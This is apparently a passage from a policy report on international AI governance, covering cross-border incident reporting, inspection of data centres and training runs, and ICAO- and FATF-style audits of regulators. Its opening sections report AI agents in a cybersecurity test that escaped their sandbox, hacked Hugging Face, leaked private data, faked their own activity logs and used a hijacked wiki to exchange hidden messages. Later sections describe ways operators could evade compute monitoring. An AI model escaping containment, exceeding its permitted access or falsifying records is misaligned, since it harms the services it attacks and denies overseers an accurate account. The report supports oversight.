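| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

European Commission officials said OpenAI had told them about the incident before it became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

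It is doubtful whether OpenAI had a legal duty to tell any AI regulator about the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, a Californian official said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That reading is open to question, because outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the state could perhaps have treated the faked logs as deception that gets around a developer's controls. But it would also have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law was not yet in force.

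Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the EU's reporting rules. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and they copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not so easily claim the exemption for it. Even then, the Commission would have had to find that the harm was serious.

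The OECD's monitor recorded the case in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which classifies it as an incident because the malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. The entry, which an AI system wrote, has the same date as OpenAI's announcement. A monitor that relies on news coverage could hardly have found OpenAI's part in the attack earlier.

Under rules like those for disease, the American focal point would have had 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to notify an international body. The agents' behaviour was unusual and they were using outside services, so the answer to two of the four questions might well have been yes. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, the notice would have been due on 23 July, two days after the public learned of the incident. If they had started with the alert on 27 June, the notice would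 have been due on 30 June, ten days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. But OpenAI's staff did not think the alert serious enough to stop the test, so the earlier notice would have required a rule that developers must report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it has caused harm.

Under a notification rule like the nuclear one, the United States would have had to notify other governments only if the effects were significant and might cross a border. OpenAI found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and OpenAI (2026) said it was telling the owners of affected services directly. If any of those owners were abroad, an international body could also have told their governments.

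Aviation rules would have changed the investigation most. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and they published their findings on 26 August. They agreed to examine only 18 days of that behaviour and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Under a version of Annex 13, a public authority would have set the scope and published a preliminary report within 30 days, and affected countries could have sent representatives.

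An international body could also have asked other developers to check their own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case. Each company decided when to disclose its incident, so the others could not be sure of learning from it in time.

Weeks later, a second OpenAI case crossed a border. Outside researchers found that the company's agents had occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the fixed deadlines clearly applied.

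### Whether the UN should receive the reports

Reporting is perhaps the function best suited to the UN among those that governments might share. A UN body could collect incident reports without entering a data centre or handling a secret model. Its reports would become more useful as more countries joined, including those that use AI but do not build it. Governments have also shared reports before through the WHO and ICAO, which are UN agencies, and the IAEA, which works closely with the UN.

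Support for reporting AI incidents across borders is fairly broad. On 23 September 2026, at a Security Council meeting on AI, Bengio asked for a common definition of incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid reporting and secure channels for sharing threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Two months later, Guterres said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would let countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

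Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A full report may describe a software flaw that nobody has repaired, and sending it to 193 governments would give it to some that want to exploit it. A UN body could instead send one notice identifying the affected product or service and how to protect it, and a second explaining the cause after the repair. This would also work for most trade secrets, but not if a government considered the model itself a military secret. Governments would probably insist on an exception for such models, since the nuclear convention leaves accidents with weapons to voluntary reporting.

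Companies also worry about liability. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed its role, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to say less. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to separate reporting from liability in the EU's rules, as aviation does, and to set up independent investigators. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database similarly attach no penalty to a report. The UN cannot grant such protection, because only national law can stop a regulator or court from using a report as evidence. Governments should limit the protection to the report itself, because if a company could escape responsibility for a breach by reporting it, the victims would bear the losses.

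Incompatible definitions are a smaller problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in force on reporting serious incidents, with different deadlines. India applies its existing six-hour reporting deadline to some attacks that use AI, while under South Korean guidance, financial firms should report as soon as there is concern that an incident may occur. But countries do not need identical laws to exchange warnings. Under the health regulations, each country keeps its own system for detecting disease and applies the four questions only when deciding whether to notify the WHO. A similar test for AI could be whether a failure was serious or unexpected and whether it might recur abroad. Countries would then not have to report most domestic incidents to the UN.

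Politics may matter more than any of these objections. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond convening discussions depends on persuading the United States and its allies, which he called "an extremely uphill task". The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Smaller arrangements may come first, though most countries would remain outside all of them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses, beginning with common categories and a secure way to report. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), but nobody has set a timetable. The signatories of the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, have promised to share alerts about serious incidents. A direct channel between the United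 States and China could also help in a crisis between them.

A UN system could start without American support, because victims and outside researchers can also report incidents. Hugging Face detected the attack on itself, and outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki. A UN office could accept reports from victims, researchers and any government, then ask the developer's government to confirm them, as the WHO did with the notice from Wuhan. That government could refuse to answer, but other countries would at least know that the office had asked. The office would still not learn of most near misses inside companies, such as the alert of 27 June, until the countries that host the developers require them to report escapes that have not yet hurt anyone.

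## Inspecting data centres and large training runs

Inspectors could check data centres and training records before anything went wrong, instead of waiting for a developer to report an incident. No international body does this for AI. The usual model for such inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, under which inspectors check that governments are not turning civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons.

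### How nuclear safeguards work

A government with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to keep accounts of the nuclear material in its civilian plants. Operators measure what arrives in each part of a plant, what leaves and what remains, and the government reports the figures to the IAEA. It also sends the agency the design of each new plant before any nuclear material goes in, so that inspectors can decide where to measure and where to put their equipment.

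Inspectors then test the accounts by comparing the operator's records with the government's reports, counting fuel assemblies, measuring some of them and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some of the tricks they look for, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have left.

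A plant that handles powders or liquids can rarely balance its accounts exactly, even when its records are honest, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 800 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could hide 8 kilograms, which may be enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must detect a loss.

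The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limit for detecting a diversion depends on how quickly the state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
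|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

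The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the glossary, in which the IAEA allows longer ones for countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material. The one-month goal is a compromise, since a state that started with metal could have the parts ready in ten days. Inspectors also accept that they will miss some diversions. When they plan how many items to measure, they aim for a 90 per cent chance of detection if they need high assurance and 20 per cent if they can accept less. They usually keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 5 per cent.

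In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities.

### Why Iraq led to wider powers

In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared facilities were under safeguards. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to the ones they inspected, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a US history of the reforms that followed. For two decades the IAEA had mostly checked declared material one facility at a time, and had rarely looked for anything a government had not declared.

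North Korea exposed the same weakness soon afterwards. The existing agreements allowed some remedies, such as testing dust for traces of nuclear material and studying satellite images, but others required new legal authority. In 1997, after what *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes as a five-year effort, the IAEA and its members agreed on a model text that governments could add to their safeguards agreements. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* page explains that a government that accepts this text must give information about every part of its nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and let inspectors into more places. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

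Inspectors still need outside tips and the government's permission to enter. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspections followed (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Since Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors have had no access to the most important ones. In June 2026, the IAEA's board adopted a resolution noting that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium for nearly a year, compared with the usual goal of a month (IAEA, 2026). In November the agency was still asking for access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

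### The same steps applied to AI

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to nuclear material. Inspectors can count them, and a frontier training run needs thousands, along with a large supply of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into two tasks. They would have to confirm that developers used their declared chips as they said, and that nobody had a large stock of undeclared ones. The IAEA failed at the nuclear equivalent of the second task in Iraq.

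Under a system modelled on nuclear safeguards, a national authority would register each advanced chip when it left the factory or entered the country, and track it until it was scrapped. A developer planning a large training run would declare the site, the number of chips, the dates and the expected number of operations. Inspectors would visit to compare the chips with the register and the records with the declaration. Between visits, instruments would monitor the site, as seals and cameras do at nuclear facilities.

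| Nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts of nuclear material | National registers of advanced chips | Proposed; the technology is nearly ready |
| Declarations to the IAEA | Declarations of large training runs | Some national and EU rules, based on developers' own figures |
| Visits by inspectors | Visits to data centres | Technically possible now; no international inspectorate |
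| Seals and cameras | Power sensors, network recorders and location checks | Experiments and designs |
| Measurements and samples | Repeating part of a training run, or meters built into chips | Research |
| Search for undeclared sites | Satellite images, electricity and trade data, whistleblowers | In use for other purposes |

Most of these ratings follow *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assessed 20 mechanisms that policy writers often mention without asking whether anyone can build them. The six for verification are the ones a treaty would need most, but they are the least developed, and only physical inspection is ready to use.

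Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed giving advanced chips unique identifiers, followed by random audits to check who holds them. A register of these chips is easier to start than one for most goods because fewer than two dozen factories made them in 2023, by a count that Ansari cites.

A register would also need to show that a chip was still where its owner said. Servers at known locations could send the chip a coded question and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to a nearby building.

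**Declarations** have the longest legal record. From October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk and puts extra duties on its developer. In both cases officials relied on the developer's own figure. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check whether that figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every run.

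Inspectors could start counting chips and reading records as soon as a government let them in. But they could not tell by looking at the chips which program had been running, because the same chips are used both to train models and to answer users' questions.

### Finding out what the chips did

The simplest evidence is electricity use. Training keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from users rises and falls. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that accuracy, an inspector would still get about 50 wrong labels a day from a data centre that ran 1,000 jobs a day. The operators in these tests were not trying to fool anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who were.

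Researchers have begun to study deception by operators. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. The recordings include training hidden inside work declared as serving users, the trick an inspector would most need to catch. Such tests are useful prototypes, but a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips, which gives a dishonest operator many more ways to disguise a run.

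Another approach is to record the traffic on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that both sides could trust to capture this traffic for later checks. The operator would not have to replace any chips. The device is so far a schematic design, and someone would still have to compare the recordings with what the developer had declared.

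Inspectors could also ask a developer to prove its account of a training run. During the run, the developer would save copies of the unfinished model at intervals and give the inspectors a short code computed from each copy. If anyone later altered a copy, it would no longer match its code. To check the account, the inspectors would pick a stretch of training between two copies, repeat it on computers that both sides trusted, and see whether they got the same result.

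Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive, but repeating a sample of it might be affordable. With 1,000 chips of the speed assumed below, inspectors would need about 29 days to repeat 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations, and about three days to repeat 0.1 per cent. However, a developer might design its data or code to pass a partial check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

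Meters inside the chips would be more direct. Some chips already count their own operations, but engineers built the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip makers had started in December 2026, the meters would be widespread enough some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

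A government with a specialist laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip's meter, but doing so on thousands would be very expensive. Ansari therefore argues that meters need only meet the standard the IAEA applies to its seals, which is that tampering should leave evidence. A hidden flaw added at the factory is a greater danger, because it would be in every chip.

People can also report what instruments miss. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. These three need little new technology, but they are less predictable than the technical layers because a government that wanted to cheat could use a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues think all six layers could eventually give meaningful evidence, but that a determined state could probably get around the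 technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

If no other checks satisfied two rival governments, they could switch the chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which each side's inspectors confirm that the other's hardware has no power. This would be easy to check but extremely costly, since the owners could not use the chips to serve customers either.

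### How often inspectors would have to look

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations it requires, the number of chips and how efficiently the developer uses them. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and that the run uses 40 per cent of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Then 20,000 chips do 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29 days.

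| Size of the run | 5,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 579 days | 145 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 58 days | 14 days | 3 days |

A yearly visit on a random day would have a 40 per cent chance of falling within the 145-day run and an 8 per cent chance of falling within the 29-day one. To reach the 90 per cent that the IAEA uses for high assurance, inspectors would have to visit about every 161 days for the longer run and every 32 days for the shorter one. The 32-day interval is close to the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium. But some of those visits would come on the last day of the shorter run. If governments wanted the same chance of finding it with at least half the training still to do, inspectors would have to visit about every 16 days.

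For a run of 10²⁵ operations on 100,000 chips, the same 90 per cent chance would require a visit every three days. It would then be simpler to have inspectors live at the site. Faster chips would shorten all these intervals.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that an inspector who arrives during a secret run will recognise it. An operator who learned that inspectors had arrived could save the half-trained model, load an innocent program and resume training after they left. Nuclear inspectors can still discover at their next visit that plutonium is missing, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was used last month for secret training or for answering customers.

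Inspectors would need a continuous record of a data centre's activity, for example from sealed power meters, and would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with it. The time between visits would then affect when they discovered a secret training run more than whether they discovered it.

The record would also have to be precise. A 29-day run on a site's 100,000 chips uses about 8 per cent of what the site can do in a year, so a 10 per cent error in the yearly total could hide it. An operator could exploit this by understating its chips' efficiency. If it declared that they ran at 30 per cent of their peak speed when they really ran at 40, it could use the difference to complete a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. This is the same problem as the plutonium plant's 1 per cent error, and it is why Baker and colleagues want better ways to estimate how much work a given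 set of chips can do.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison with nuclear controls is strongest for hardware. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance is in the United States and about 15 per cent is in China, so an agreement between the two countries could cover about 90 per cent of it. Chip supply is even more concentrated. Belfield notes that each sensitive good covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

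Smuggling has made little difference to this so far. Gomes describes a network that American authorities broke up in 2025 after it had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. They would take 19 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only two months to complete one of 10²⁵.

The concentration of large computers in a few countries helps inspection less politically than technically. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, offer only selected facilities for IAEA safeguards. The agency's strongest powers apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China also have almost all the largest AI computers, so inspectors would most need to visit those two countries, but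 neither has accepted international inspection of these computers.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest once training is over, because a finished model is a file that a thief or an employee can copy in hours, while plutonium cannot be copied. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Inspectors who found every large data centre would still not know how many copies existed or who was using them.

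Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a government could divide a large run among smaller data centres that each look harmless. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. One such project exchanged data between sites only once every 38 minutes, which makes the connection hard to spot. These models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can work for frontier models. If it can, inspectors would have to watch many more sites.

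Scher and Thiergart considered limiting the speed of the links between chips, so that the chips could still serve users but could not train a large model together. They found such limits harder to fake than other simple measures, but saw many drawbacks. Better methods of distributed training would also make the limits less effective.

Rising efficiency may be the hardest problem, because the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as developers find better methods. By contrast, the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. A treaty that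 covered only runs above that figure would not have covered those models.

If governments lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, they would have many more runs to check and about a tenth of the time to find each one. Some researchers have argued for raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because ordinary training runs keep growing. That would reduce regulators' work and, according to Kaplan, exempt most of Anthropic's recent models.

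Any fixed compute threshold also leaves gaps. A developer can adapt a finished model with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that means a day or two of work on 20,000 chips. A developer can also train a large model, never release it and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Ansari concludes that governments will eventually have to supplement compute thresholds with tests of what models can do. Inspectors could still tell the testers which models exist, including those that a company has not announced.

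### What comparative studies conclude

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons for AI from the nuclear comparison. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. They point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead the research and that governments disagree about the danger. Many recommend combining features of several institutions instead of copying one. An earlier study by Baker takes the minority view that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear weapons verification has been, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

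Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that we can learn even from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. Her example is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could easily make the same objection to an inspection system that the United States designed while it owned three-quarters of the computing power.

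Two weapons treaties offer evidence that inspection matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its staff routinely inspect members' facilities and investigate accusations, and they have watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and no formal procedure for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which other countries learned about from defectors.

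Wasil and colleagues, who compared these two treaties with three other arrangements, conclude that verification is essential and that its absence has undermined the biological convention. The contrast is real, but the weapons also differ in how easy they are to find. Chemical weapons are bulky and need large plants, while someone can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample in an ordinary laboratory. Inspectors might therefore have struggled to find the Soviet programme even with full powers. Chips, like chemical weapons, are easier to find than finished models, which can be hidden much as microbes can.

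Inspection did not stop every violation of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention and still used chemical weapons. The inspectors' evidence made the violation much harder to deny, and other members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a proposed verification system in 2001. One of its objections was that visits might reveal companies' confidential information. AI developers have at least as much to protect, since a rival could use a stolen model the same day. This is a good reason to develop methods that let inspectors confirm how many operations a training run used without seeing the model or its data.

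The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles may be a better guide than the IAEA for an agreement between the United States and China, because each side inspected the other. Under START I, inspectors stayed at certain sites day and night and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Its successor, New START, replaced this with periodic visits and data exchanges. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because permanent monitoring was expensive and the two sides trusted each other more by then.

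Stationing inspectors permanently at data centres would suit a 29-day training run better than periodic visits, and there are few enough of the largest data centres to make this affordable. The arrangement would still depend on relations between the two governments. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

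Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, and contests in which experts try to defeat the instruments. Neither needs a treaty, so a government could start by letting foreign engineers attach meters to one civilian data centre while its own staff tried to hide a training run from them. If the engineers missed it, the two governments would know which instruments to improve before relying on them.

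## International audits of national AI regulators

Foreign inspectors in a data centre may learn its owner's secrets. An international body can avoid much of this problem by auditing national regulators instead of companies. The body sets minimum standards, each regulator applies them to the firms in its own country, and the body's auditors check whether the regulator does its job. They read laws, question officials and review a sample of licences, but seldom need to see a model or its training data. However, the auditors depend on the regulator's own files, which may be poor if the regulator is weak or too close to the companies.

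Governments have used international audits of national regulators for decades in aviation and in the fight against money laundering. In both fields the auditors cannot punish a state. The pressure comes from other countries and their banks, which may restrict business with a state that does badly.

### How auditors examine aviation regulators

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, began auditing its members in 1999. By January 2025 it had covered 187 of its 193 member states, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic, according to ICAO. An audit has five stages:

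1. The state submits information about its aviation industry and its regulator, which ICAO uses to decide how many auditors to send and for how long.
2. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, such as whether the regulator has enough inspectors and follows up the faults they find. The list for 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions.
3. ICAO records a finding for each question on which the state cannot show enough evidence. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions that it passes.
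4. The state corrects the problems. ICAO closes a finding only after checking the evidence, sometimes on a second visit.
5. Between audits, ICAO can demand information. If the state does not reply properly, it may get another finding.

If a regulator lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO issues a "significant safety concern" and sends the details to every member.

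The overall score gives every question the same weight, so a state could fail 39 of the 790 questions and still score 95 per cent, even if one of the 39 was about a cause of crashes. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

### Closing markets to airlines from states that fail

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign aviation regulators against ICAO's standards. If a regulator falls short, the FAA can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. In practice, airlines that already fly there can usually continue but not expand, and others cannot start.

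Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand* reported that Thailand met only 21 of 100 criteria in an ICAO audit in January 2015. Japan and South Korea then blocked new routes by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai government set up a new regulator, which re-examined the airlines' licences. ICAO lifted its safety concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

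The European Union bans individual airlines and sometimes every airline from a country. Passport News (2026) reported that the EU's list had 154 airlines in June 2026, down from 169 a year earlier. The EU had just removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines, which had been banned for almost 20 years. After an audit in 2016, ICAO and experts from four countries had helped the Kyrgyz regulator resolve a significant safety concern. A state can therefore satisfy the international auditor and still wait years for its airlines to regain access to its largest markets.

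### What the aviation audits changed

Aviation regulators have improved on average, but unevenly. In ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the average score of 159 states rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024. When ICAO audited states again, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.

The scores for the eight parts of a regulator's work are more revealing.

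| Part of the regulator's work | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Institutions and funding | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

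Scores for the first five parts, which cover what a state sets up, rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for the last three, which cover how the regulator then uses it, rose by only 3.7. This could be because some states were writing rules mainly to satisfy the auditors, although it also takes longer to train good inspectors than to publish a manual.

The gap between law and practice is widest in poorer regions. West and Central African states scored 83 per cent for their aviation laws, close to the 85 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. But they scored 36 per cent for resolving safety problems, compared with 70 per cent in the European region. Across all regions, 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines pay more. An AI regulator would have the same problem, and it would probably be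 worse.

It is harder to tell whether the audits made flying safer. Fatal accidents have fallen since the 1970s despite a large increase in traffic, but ICAO credits better technology and other safety measures as well as its audits. A good score also doesn't guarantee good oversight. The United States had done well in its audit, yet the FAA left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Auditors of AI regulators would need to examine how much of the testing a regulator leaves to developers.

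The programme is also slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports 20 audits and related activities in 2025, with 7 postponements. At that rate, ICAO would take almost ten years to audit every member once. It made 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. It is now considering a time limit on old audit results. An auditor of AI regulators would need such a limit from the start.

### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on states

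The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Together with its regional partner bodies, it covers more than 200 countries and territories. Most of the evaluators who assess a country are officials from other member countries.

The evaluators first compare a country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations. They then visit for about two weeks to judge whether the system works, using 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. FATF's members discuss the report before publishing it. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it does too little, FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan of what to fix and by when. FATF puts the most serious cases, which have included Iran and North Korea, on its "black list"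 and asks its members to apply extra checks or stronger measures to business with those countries.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks treat it as a warning, so payments take longer and cost more. In 2021 Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of capital into a country by 7.6 per cent of national income on average. The figure is uncertain because countries on the list often have other economic problems, but governments clearly want to get off the list. South Africa joined it in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete, and left in October 2025 after completing them.

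The share of countries that satisfied FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. As in aviation, practice has lagged behind the law. FATF's 2022 review found that 52 per cent of countries had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9 per cent applied them effectively. Nobody can reliably measure whether criminals now launder less money.

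FATF has also been easier on powerful countries. For a study published in 2014, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Firms in tax havens, which had been under pressure from international lists, asked for proper identification more often than firms in the United States did. FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on company ownership in 2016, but FATF has never put the country on its grey list.

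Poorer countries can suffer even when they pose little risk to the financial system. Some banks find it cheaper to drop customers there than to check them, which makes it harder for migrant workers to send money home. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time. FATF took 35 years to make this change, and an AI auditor would do well to set such criteria at the start.

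### Jurisdictional certification for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for AI. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries or blocs such as the EU) whose regulation met a minimum standard. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would be subject to such regulation.

In one proposed example of a standard, each country would license large models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed firms. The threshold for models is 10²⁴ operations, which 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete in about 35 hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. That threshold would now cover many ordinary models, though under the proposal it would need regular adjustment.

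Certified countries would ban imports of goods that use AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. In the strongest version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law to be certified, so they apply automatically when another country fails certification. Punishing a violation normally takes political will, but in this version it would happen unless governments found the will to stop it.

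| | ICAO | FATF | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | ICAO's auditors, some on loan from states | Officials from other countries | Its own staff |
| What they check | Up to 790 questions | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | Laws, and the capacity to enforce them |
| Result | A score, and a warning for urgent risks | Grades, and two public lists | Certified or not |
| What a failing state may lose | Air routes | Capital and cheap banking | Export markets for AI, and supplies of chips |

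The AI organisation would inspect firms only if their government asked it to. Small countries could hire its experts instead of building a testing laboratory, while the United States and China would presumably keep foreign staff away from their developers. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major countries could start the scheme and that the trade restrictions would encourage others to join.

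Belfield proposed a narrower version in 2024, in which only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. Customs officers could enforce this version much more easily, because chips are physical objects.

### One country's certification, failure and repair

Suppose a country called Arden has one AI developer, which sells medical software abroad, and four large data centres that run on imported chips. The details and deadlines below are invented because Trager and colleagues do not specify most of them.

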